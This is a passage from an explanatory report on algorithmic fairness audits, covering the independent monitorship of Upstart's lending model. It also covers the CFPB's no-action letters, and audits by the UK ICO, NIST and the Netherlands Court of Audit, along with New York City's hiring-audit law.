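Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record race, so the team used estimates based on surnames and addresses. Someone with an even chance of being Black or white counted as half a person in each group. The team compared models that used all of Upstart's inputs with a simple model that predicted from the size of each group. It scored them by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The race results are in Relman Colfax's second report (November 2021), and the sex and age results are in its third (September 2022).

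| Characteristic predicted | Guessing from group sizes | Regression with all inputs | Random forest with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The inputs improved the guesses about race only slightly, and no single variable stood out. The monitor concluded that none was likely to be a proxy for race. But it warned that a machine-learning model combines its inputs in ways this test can't detect, so the monitor could not rule out a hidden proxy. Errors in the estimated race labels would also make race look harder to predict than it is.

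Age was different because the inputs were good at identifying older borrowers. The team trained the model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 or over, with and without the suspect variables. A variable that only signalled whether someone was 62 or over would not improve predictions within either group. The variables slightly improved predictions within at least one group, so they were not merely proxies for age.

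The monitor nevertheless advised caution with variables such as graduation year. Upstart already capped some variables that measure time. With a cap, a lender might treat all accounts open for ten years or more alike, so that the model can't use the extra years to identify older people. Upstart agreed to cap the less traditional variables more tightly.

### The gap in approvals

A model without proxies can still have what US law calls a disparate impact, meaning a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it. The legal test has three steps. The first is whether the model disproportionately disadvantages the group, and the second is whether it serves a legitimate business need. If both are true, the third is whether a less discriminatory alternative could serve the same need.

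In the first step, the monitor calculated approval ratios much like the impact ratio described earlier, but always against a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants or men. It looked for alternatives whenever a ratio was below 0.90. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and the monitor justified it by noting that an automated model is relatively easy to change and retest.

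Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022. Women's approval rates were also lower than men's, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Hispanic applicants did slightly better than white applicants at first and slightly worse by 2022. The exact ratios are not public. A table in the second report gives a made-up example in which the ratio for Black applicants rises from 68% to 88%.

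These comparisons deliberately ignore differences in creditworthiness. If the team had compared only people with the same credit score, it would have assumed that no other score could measure creditworthiness more fairly. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for alternatives and does not prove that a lender broke the law.

Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat worse interest rates, but the gaps were below the monitor's threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), a joint announcement, reported that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". This overstates the evidence, which shows only that the disparities were small by the monitor's standard.

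Upstart had told the CFPB that its own tests found no unlawful discrimination. But when Relman Colfax applied its thresholds to Upstart's internal results for early 2021, those results also showed a significant gap for Black applicants.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Upstart's software works in three stages. A machine-learning model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early, a pricing program turns the prediction into an interest rate, and the applicant receives an offer if the rate is within a bank's limits. The monitor concentrated on the first stage, expecting a fairer prediction to lead to fairer rates and approvals. Its search went as follows:

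1. The team used an optimisation program to find combinations of variables that it could remove to narrow the gap between groups.
2. It adjusted the settings that control training and retrained the model.
3. It measured each new model's prediction error.
4. It ran the models through Upstart's pricing and approval stages for 100,000 applicants from early 2021, and calculated the approval ratios.
5. It ruled out models that lost too much accuracy, failed ordinary validation, or created or worsened a significant gap for another group.

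It then focused on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | Higher still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

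Upstart collects a fee for each loan, so either model would have increased its direct income. The banks and investors would have borne the losses and might eventually have taken their money elsewhere.

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, although the monitor had evidence that the model overestimated defaults. The data also include only people Upstart had approved, so the estimates leave out any profit from good borrowers the model had rejected.

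Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. The monitor preferred Model 2 because its loss of accuracy was within the range the monitor considered acceptable.

### Upstart replaces the model

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, a fairer version of Upstart's model, but Upstart updated its model before the team had finished. The team had not yet checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others, and it never did. By September 2022, the applications used to test the alternatives were about a year and a half old. That month, Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart use the team's search method on future versions of its model.

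Confidentiality was one reason the work was slow. Upstart and the monitor had to design safeguards for the data, and Relman Colfax's final report (March 2024) says this made the testing much slower than a company's own tests or a regulator's confidential review. The safeguards that made Upstart willing to open its model also made late findings more likely.

Upstart adopted most of the method. It improved the fairness tests it runs before every model update, began searching for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90, and copied the monitor's test for proxies. These checks come early enough to affect the version under development. But Upstart runs them itself, and the outside monitoring ended in March 2024.

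### How much accuracy can an alternative lose?

Upstart rejected one central recommendation about how to decide whether an alternative is accurate enough. The agreement had called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" without specifying how much loss was acceptable.

Both sides tested models by dividing past loans into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the one left out. They repeated this until each part had been left out. The following invented figures show how the two sides could disagree about the same results, where a lower error is better.

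| Test | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | 5 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitor would ask how precisely these tests measure the existing model. The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so the likely range for its average error is roughly 493 to 507. The alternative's average error of 505 is inside that range, so the monitor would call the two models comparable. Upstart would compare the models test by test. The alternative is worse on every test, by an average of 5 with a standard error of 0.3, so Upstart would call it less accurate.

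In Upstart's case, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points, so Model 2 (4.8 points worse) was inside the range and Model 4 (15.3 points worse) was outside it. With the 15 or more tests that Upstart normally runs, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have been inside it.

Relman Colfax argued that by releasing a model, Upstart accepts that the error might fall anywhere in this range. The monitor also tested a simplified model and a fairer alternative on later loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. Relman Colfax treated this result with caution, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose which variables to remove.

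Its strongest argument was that a lender following Upstart's rule, which rejects any less accurate alternative, will rarely adopt a fairer model. Developers tune the existing model to do well on one measure of accuracy, so a fairer model usually does slightly worse on it. If the lender rejects fairer models for this reason, its fairness tests could become "window-dressing".

Upstart replied that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because the banks and investors that supply the money are very sensitive to errors. Its usual practice gives this some support, since it generally wants an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model. A loss of 4.8 points is not trivial by that standard.

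Upstart also has the better statistical method for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range widens because some batches of loans are harder to predict than others, even though this affects both models alike. The range also narrows as a lender gathers more data, so a large lender could reject an alternative that a small one would have to accept, for reasons unrelated to their businesses.

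But Upstart's method does not show whether a loss of accuracy matters, because with enough data it would detect a difference too small to affect profits. A limit chosen in advance on business grounds would avoid both problems. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already use one. If they would tolerate a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure before rebuilding a model, they accept the same drop in a fairer alternative. The monitor acknowledged that a court might still prefer Upstart's stricter test.

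Upstart proposed finding alternatives through adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training. It said this could reduce disparities substantially, and its head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, said its measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the technique for approval gaps only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not validate the technique because the two sides had reached an impasse and the monitorship was ending. As a result, the public has almost no evidence about the method Upstart chose, though it does have a detailed account of an alternative that Upstart never used.

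### Advance notice to a regulator

A government agency, the CFPB, was also in contact with Upstart during development. It had given Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017 and issued a second on 30 November 2020, the day before the monitoring agreement. In the second letter, the CFPB (2020) promised that for 36 months it would not take action against Upstart for alleged discrimination by its model, provided that the company met certain conditions.

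Upstart had to notify the CFPB of significant changes to the model before making them. It also had to supply documentation, test regularly for differences between groups, report the results and research less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB could therefore examine a new version before Upstart used it on any applicant, with the company's formal participation. This is an exception to the pattern Birhane and colleagues described, in which governments audit from outside and after the fact.

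The arrangement was still less than a full audit, because Upstart did the required testing itself. In 2019, under the first letter, the CFPB published Upstart's finding that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower. The CFPB had not repeated the analysis itself.

On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to study them, but Upstart instead asked it to end its no-action letter, saying it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). The CFPB terminated the letter on 8 June, after which Upstart could change its model without waiting for review. The CFPB could again take action against Upstart for discrimination, but it no longer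 had a right to advance notice of changes. It had been able to inspect changes early only while Upstart considered the legal protection worth the delay.

### US law in late 2026

The CFPB has since rejected disparate impact, the legal theory behind the search for alternatives. A rule in force since 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not cover it. The agency had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the rule and that most commenters opposed it. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to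 Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The courts may disagree with the CFPB. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. LDF, which had signed the agreement with Upstart, represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* identifies this as the second such case.

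Disparate-impact claims remained possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the CFPB issued its rule in April, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. But that Act covers only housing-related loans, so it does little for someone seeking an ordinary personal loan from Upstart. State rules also face challenges. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that New Jersey is pushing lenders towards race-conscious decisions.

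LDF and the SBPC could offer Upstart a promise not to sue. If the new federal rule survives, that promise will matter less to the next lender, and campaigners seeking a similar agreement over personal loans will have to rely mainly on state law or the lender's concern for its reputation.

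## Government auditors in the United Kingdom, the United States and the Netherlands

The CFPB could inspect Upstart's changes early only because Upstart had agreed. This differs from the pattern Birhane and colleagues describe, in which governments that audit AI themselves tend to do so from outside, after deployment and "separate from formal corporate participation". But the two agencies they studied, the ICO and NIST, rely on companies' cooperation for much of their AI work. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which their survey leaves out, can examine government algorithms without anyone's permission.

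### How the ICO audits an organisation

The ICO enforces data-protection law, so it can look at any AI system that uses personal data. In a consensual audit, an organisation asks for an audit or accepts the ICO's offer of one, and the two sides agree on the scope. In a compulsory audit, the ICO serves an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The notice can require the organisation to let auditors onto its premises, hand over documents, demonstrate its equipment and make staff available for interview. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal, but if it refuses to comply without appealing, the ICO can fine it.

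The ICO's auditors read documents, test procedures and interview key staff, then rate assurance as high, reasonable, limited or very limited. The rating reflects how confident the ICO is that the organisation's procedures keep it within the law. It does not measure a model's accuracy, so a lender with sound procedures could earn a good rating even if the auditors never recalculated its approval rates.

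The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO order a company to commission and pay for a report from a person the ICO approves. The report's author would be an internal auditor under the contract-based definition, even though the state ordered the work.

### What the ICO found in recruitment software

The ICO's most detailed published audit work on AI concerns software that finds, screens and ranks job candidates. It audited several developers and providers of this software, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024 and issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. The ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted every recommendation at least in part.

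The companies consented to the audits, so the auditors could see information that outsiders rarely get. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, called the resulting insight unprecedented because companies usually guard such information closely.

The ICO found that many providers monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and corrected the problems they detected, but some had not tested accuracy properly, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO told these providers to ask candidates directly and to check regularly for discrimination.

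Guessing which group people belong to can spoil a fairness test, because wrong labels make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool shortlists 60% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and the software mislabels one in five of each. The group labelled as men is then 80% men and 20% women, and 57% of it is shortlisted. For the group labelled as women, the rate is 48%. The ratio comes out at 0.84, so the provider believes its tool meets the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who read only the test report would reach the same conclusion unless she asked where the labels came from. Upstart's monitor had to use estimated labels for race, but a recruitment company can usually ask its candidates.

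These audits were ex post for the tools in use, but they also covered the tools' development. One audited company said it was evaluating what it had done to minimise bias in training and testing. The law firm BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) describes the audits as part of the ICO's "upstream monitoring" of AI. "Upstream" here refers to the supply chain rather than timing, since the ICO audited the developers, whose mistakes can affect every employer that buys their software. For an employer still choosing a tool, the findings arrived before deployment.

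The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*. They therefore did not cover analysis of candidates' faces in video interviews, a feature that HireVue had dropped after criticism.

The ICO's announcement also does not name the companies, so an employer could learn that some tools guess ethnicity, but not whether its own tool does. The ICO published a list of questions for buyers to ask instead. It said it had confirmed that the companies carried out its recommended actions, but the announcement quotes one company as still "actively working to implement" them. Without results for each company, outsiders can't tell how much had changed.

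In August 2025 the ICO published an audit of facial recognition at South Wales Police and Gwent Police, which were already using the technology on the public.

### Why the Clearview fine was not the result of an audit

Birhane and colleagues list fines among the effects of the ICO's work, including one of £17 million against Clearview AI, a US company that built a face-search database from photographs collected online. But the ICO statement they cite, from November 2021, announced only a provisional intention to fine the company. In May 2022 the ICO set the fine at £7,552,800 and ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete the data it already held.

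Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because the company's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies and their contractors. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back, so more than three years after the ICO imposed the fine, no tribunal had decided whether Clearview should pay it.

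Clearview's fine came from an investigation, which starts from a suspected breach, needs no consent and can end in a penalty. The case was external, ex post and adversarial, which is how the survey describes government auditing. The recruitment audits, by contrast, were cooperative and ended in advice. If companies that volunteered for audits were regularly fined, few would volunteer, and the ICO would have to rely on its compulsory powers.

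### NIST tests the algorithms that developers send

NIST cannot make a company submit to a test. A developer that wants NIST to evaluate its face recognition algorithm signs a participation agreement and sends compiled software, which NIST runs on government computers without seeing the source code. The test uses photographs the developer has never seen, and NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

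In a one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In a one-to-many test, it searches a large collection for a match, as when police look for a suspect. In either test, the software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match).

In December 2019 NIST published a study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka on how these errors varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

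False match rates varied much more between groups than false non-match rates did. In one-to-one tests, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. With a hundredfold gap, a door lock that let in one white impostor in 10,000 would let in one Asian or African American impostor in 100. The gap depended heavily on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, which suggested that the choice of training photographs might matter.

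NIST could not test that explanation because it had no access to the training data. But it did have reliable demographic information, which most black-box auditors lack. It could take sex, age and country of birth from government records, although country of birth is only a rough substitute for race.

NIST has kept testing new algorithms, so the 2019 figures are out of date. In 2023 it split the programme into one part for recognising people and another for analysing images, for example to estimate someone's age. Its online face recognition results now break down false matches by sex, age and region of birth, so a buyer can compare current algorithms without relying on 2019 averages.

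Two features of the tests count against the survey's claim. Developers take part by choice, so a company can avoid scrutiny by staying away. Amazon submitted no algorithm for the 2019 study, although it was selling its Rekognition service to police at the time. NIST also receives many prototypes from developers' research laboratories, so a tested version might already be on sale, go on sale months later or never be released. A developer can also use its results to revise the algorithm and submit a new version, which makes the test ex ante for the version it eventually sells.

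It is debatable whether these tests are audits. NIST works separately from the developers and tests a specific algorithm, but it sets no pass mark and does not require anyone to fix a bad result. Birhane and colleagues say that NIST has conducted no audits with specific impacts. The face tests are relevant to the claim about how governments audit only if they count as audits, and in that case they contradict it, since they depend on companies' participation and some take place before release.

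In August 2024 another part of NIST, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. This access also required the companies' consent.

### The Dutch state audits itself

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the national auditor, not a court of law, and has a legal right to the information it needs from ministries and many of the public bodies that work for them. Its framework for examining algorithms (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021), which Amsterdam later used on Smart Check, covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

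A year later the auditors applied it to nine algorithms. They chose algorithms of several technical types, from several policy areas, that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains that every algorithm also had to be in use, so the auditors excluded pilots and algorithms that the government had stopped using.

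The auditors examined only models in use, which made the audit ex post by design and excluded retired models and pilots. They had first picked a model that the tax authority's benefits department had used to select applications for manual checks. The data-protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But the auditors dropped it because the department had stopped using it in July 2020. They also dropped a promising pilot to detect misuse of personal care budgets. The same restriction would have excluded a model like Smart Check, which never got beyond a trial.

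| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fine-collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for Covid-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
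| Tax authority's benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several counts |
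| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

The auditors asked each organisation to explain, with documents, how it limited each risk in the framework. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard was effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent their findings to the organisation for comment, considered any new evidence and then decided how much risk remained. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element.

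An algorithm could therefore fail the audit without being unfair. Six of the nine algorithms failed, three of those mainly because the organisations could not show that only authorised staff could access the data or change the algorithm. The headline result combines these weak access controls with possible discrimination. The auditors had also deliberately chosen risky algorithms, so they warned against applying the result to the whole government.

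### What statutory access did and did not reveal

The framework covers work done well before deployment. Auditors using it check, among other things, whether the developers recorded the reasons for their design, justified their training settings, kept training and test data separate, and weighed how understandable the model was against how well it performed.

The records needed to answer such questions were sometimes missing. The enterprise agency used experience from earlier rounds of Covid-19 support to improve later versions of its risk model. But it kept no analysis comparing what businesses had applied for with what they received, so the auditors could not establish whether the model had led to the right decisions.

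The auditors usually had no trouble getting access to the models and could explain in outline how they worked. The exception was the passport-photo checker, whose development and management the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced to a private supplier without clear terms about the algorithm. Neither the office nor the auditors knew which features of a photograph the software used. If it had rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office would have had no way to see why. The auditors' legal right to examine the office was of little help, because the office didn't have this information.

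The auditors found that most of the organisations did not check for bias. They therefore could not rule out that some algorithms treated certain groups unfairly, but they did not establish that any did. The journalists who audited Smart Check went further despite having weaker rights, because Amsterdam agreed to run their tests on real applicants' data. The national auditors mostly judged safeguards from documents and interviews, much as the ICO does.

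The police's crime-prediction system did not use nationality, although the police had collected that information unnecessarily. The system learned from past crime records. If police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, the records would contain more of the crimes committed there, and the system might then send officers back to those neighbourhoods. The auditors identified this risk, but measuring it would have required a separate study.

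### What happened after the audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit can report to parliament, but it cannot order anyone to switch off an algorithm. The state secretary for digitalisation asked the responsible IT and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. Their answers satisfied her that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. The court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) nevertheless praises her for acting immediately.

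Some of the audited bodies did not accept the findings. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and urges the responsible minister to make both address the risks.

The justice minister defended the police on one point, in answers published by the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2022). The auditors had cited general data-protection law in marking the police down for not assessing the effects on privacy. The minister objected that a separate law governs police data. That law's rule on such assessments came into force only after the police began using the system, and the police had concluded that the rule did not apply to the system. The minister and the auditors disagreed about which legal standard applied, not about the facts.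 Any audit that applies one framework to very different organisations has this weakness.

*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, a letter from the interior ministry to parliament in February 2025, reported that the Court of Audit was examining three algorithms, as in previous years. The organisations concerned already knew which ones, but the auditors could not yet tell parliament.

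In a wider inventory in October 2024, the Dutch auditors found that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use. Only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. The inventory included the experiments that the 2022 audit had left out, but the auditors did not audit each system.

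The Algemene Rekenkamer audited the police again in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in May 2026. It examined iTrechter, software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that might indicate crime. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year.

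The police had still not assessed the effects on privacy, and this time the auditors stated that the law required them to. The approval procedure also did not cover indirect discrimination, which can happen when innocent behaviour that triggers an alert is more common in one group. The police said they adjust a profile when they notice this. But they did not record what the alerts led to, so nobody could work out how many were useful or whether innocent drivers from some groups were stopped more often.

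### Government audits and audits that companies commission

| Audit | Who decides that it happens | What the auditor can see | What the public sees | What can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, consensual | Both sides | Documents, staff and systems within the agreed scope | For recruitment tools, combined findings without company names | Nothing directly, but the ICO can investigate |
| ICO, compulsory | The ICO | Whatever the notice lawfully demands | A summary, if the ICO publishes one | A separate enforcement notice or fine |
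| NIST face tests | The developer | Outputs, on government photographs | Results for each named developer | Nothing |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The Court of Audit | Documents, staff and models, unless a supplier withholds them | A full report naming each organisation | Nothing directly, but parliament can press the minister |
| Commissioned by a company | The company | Whatever the contract allows | Often a summary or a redacted report | Nothing, unless the contract provides for it |

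Government auditors are more independent than private auditors. Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access, and Google chose BSR, but a Dutch agency cannot replace the Court of Audit with a friendlier auditor. This advantage is smaller when the audited organisation can refuse the audit. A recruitment company that disliked the ICO's terms could have turned down a consensual audit, although it would have known that the ICO also had compulsory powers.

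An independent auditor does not necessarily examine a system more closely than one commissioned by the company. The assessors at OpenAI may see checkpoints and training data, while NIST sees only what a finished algorithm does with a photograph. Upstart's monitor retrained the lending model to look for fairer versions, and none of the three government bodies published anything comparable. Company-commissioned audits can be narrower in scope because the company helps decide what the auditor examines. The ICO's mandate also limits its audits, which can cover whether a hiring tool uses personal data fairly but not whether the tool picks good employees.

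Government auditors have less power to compel change than one might expect. The Dutch algorithms that failed their audit stayed in use. While it lasted, Upstart's agreement with its critics had more force than a report to parliament, because the critics could end it and sue if the company refused a recommendation.

Governments can also require companies to hire auditors instead of doing the work themselves. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) review the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which both require online platforms to assess risks, including those from their algorithms. They warn that traditional auditing firms may come to dominate the work, and that ambitious methods could be lost through subcontracting and tight deadlines. An auditor paid by the platform is still internal under the contract-based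 definition, even when the law requires the audit. More such laws will therefore not necessarily produce more audits of the kind the survey attributes to governments.

### How far the claim holds

Most of the audits described here were ex post. The ICO examined recruitment tools already on the market, and the Dutch auditors considered only systems in use. NIST's face tests are the main exception, because NIST accepts algorithms that no customer has bought.

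"External" is harder to apply. The Court of Audit is external to the agencies it examines in that it has no contract with them, but it belongs to the same state. NIST has a signed agreement with every developer it tests, so it might count as internal by the same reasoning that makes METR an internal auditor at Anthropic. That would be an odd label for a federal agency, so the contract-based definition was probably not written with voluntary government testing in mind.

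The part about corporate participation is the least accurate. It fits the Clearview investigation, but the ICO's recruitment audits and NIST's face tests, in the form they took, required companies to agree to take part. In the Netherlands, the auditors were examining the government itself, but they could not see inside the passport-photo software because its supplier had not committed to letting anyone inspect it.

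Governments have also usually relied on consent to see systems early, as with NIST's prototypes and the CFPB's advance notice from Upstart. The ICO could compel early access by serving an assessment notice on a developer that was still training its model, because data-protection law already applies during development. But it would first have to know that the model existed, and a company has little reason to announce an unfinished product.

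## New York City's hiring law: yearly audits paid for by the audited side

In 2020 HireVue, a US company whose software assesses job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. No law required the audit, so HireVue could decide what ORCAA would examine and how to present the result. ORCAA examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the report, objected that it did not support such a broad claim. ORCAA had not examined the assessments that had drawn the most criticism, including those that analysed candidates' faces.

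The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how a company that submits to an inadequate audit can claim credit without doing the work. Hiring a frank auditor doesn't necessarily help. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with an often harsh 89-page report, but the company chose which recommendations to adopt and said it would not make every change.

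New York City's hiring law lets the employer or the software vendor choose and pay the auditor. But it specifies what the auditor must calculate at a minimum, and it requires the employer to publish the result.

### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States.

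Whether the law covers a tool depends on the words "substantially assist or replace", which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. If a recruiter gives a candidate's score and interview equal weight, the law doesn't cover the tool.

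An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results before using the tool (Tierney, 2023, *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*). It must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

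The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP does not choose the auditor. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor can commission the audit, but the employer is responsible for ensuring that it is done. The law calls these auditors independent, but they are internal under the contract-based definition used here.

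### One calculation for each group

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. Suppose a tool decides which of 1,000 applicants, all either Black or white, get an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
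|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 234 | 46.8% | 0.94 |
| White applicants | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 34 | 34% | 0.68 |

Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole are both above the four-fifths mark of 0.8. Black women are well below it, at 34% ÷ 50% = 0.68, while the other three combinations each have a rate of 50%. Requiring audits to examine combinations is one of the law's strengths. The reporters who examined Amsterdam's welfare model had no figures for combinations, so they could not check whether it was biased against migrant women.

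When a tool gives scores and leaves the cut-off to the employer, as many do, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of everyone in the data. That count can hide differences among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women are above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the employer would still publish 0.92.

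Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer whose audit found the 0.68 ratio in the table could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

### What the auditor can leave out

The required calculation does not cover age or disability. The auditor also does not have to check whether high scorers turn out to be good employees, or examine the model, its training data or the developers' records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore do much more than the minimum, but an employer can choose one who does only what is required.

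As with other tests of outputs alone, the published figures can't show what a vendor did to make its tool fairer. One vendor might have reweighted its training data to raise Black women's selection rate from 25% to 34%, while another reached 34% by chance, without ever testing for bias. Both could publish the table above, and the law does not require the auditor to ask for the development records that would show the difference.

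The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as the law firm Seyfarth notes. With 10,000 applicants, that could be a group of 190 people. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

People whose sex or race the employer doesn't know are a larger problem. The auditor has to report how many there are but leaves them out of the calculations. DCWP doesn't let the auditor guess their sex or race, which avoids the errors the ICO found when recruitment software inferred ethnicity from names. But if 6,000 of 10,000 applicants decline to state their race, the published racial ratios cover only the other 4,000, who may differ from those who declined.

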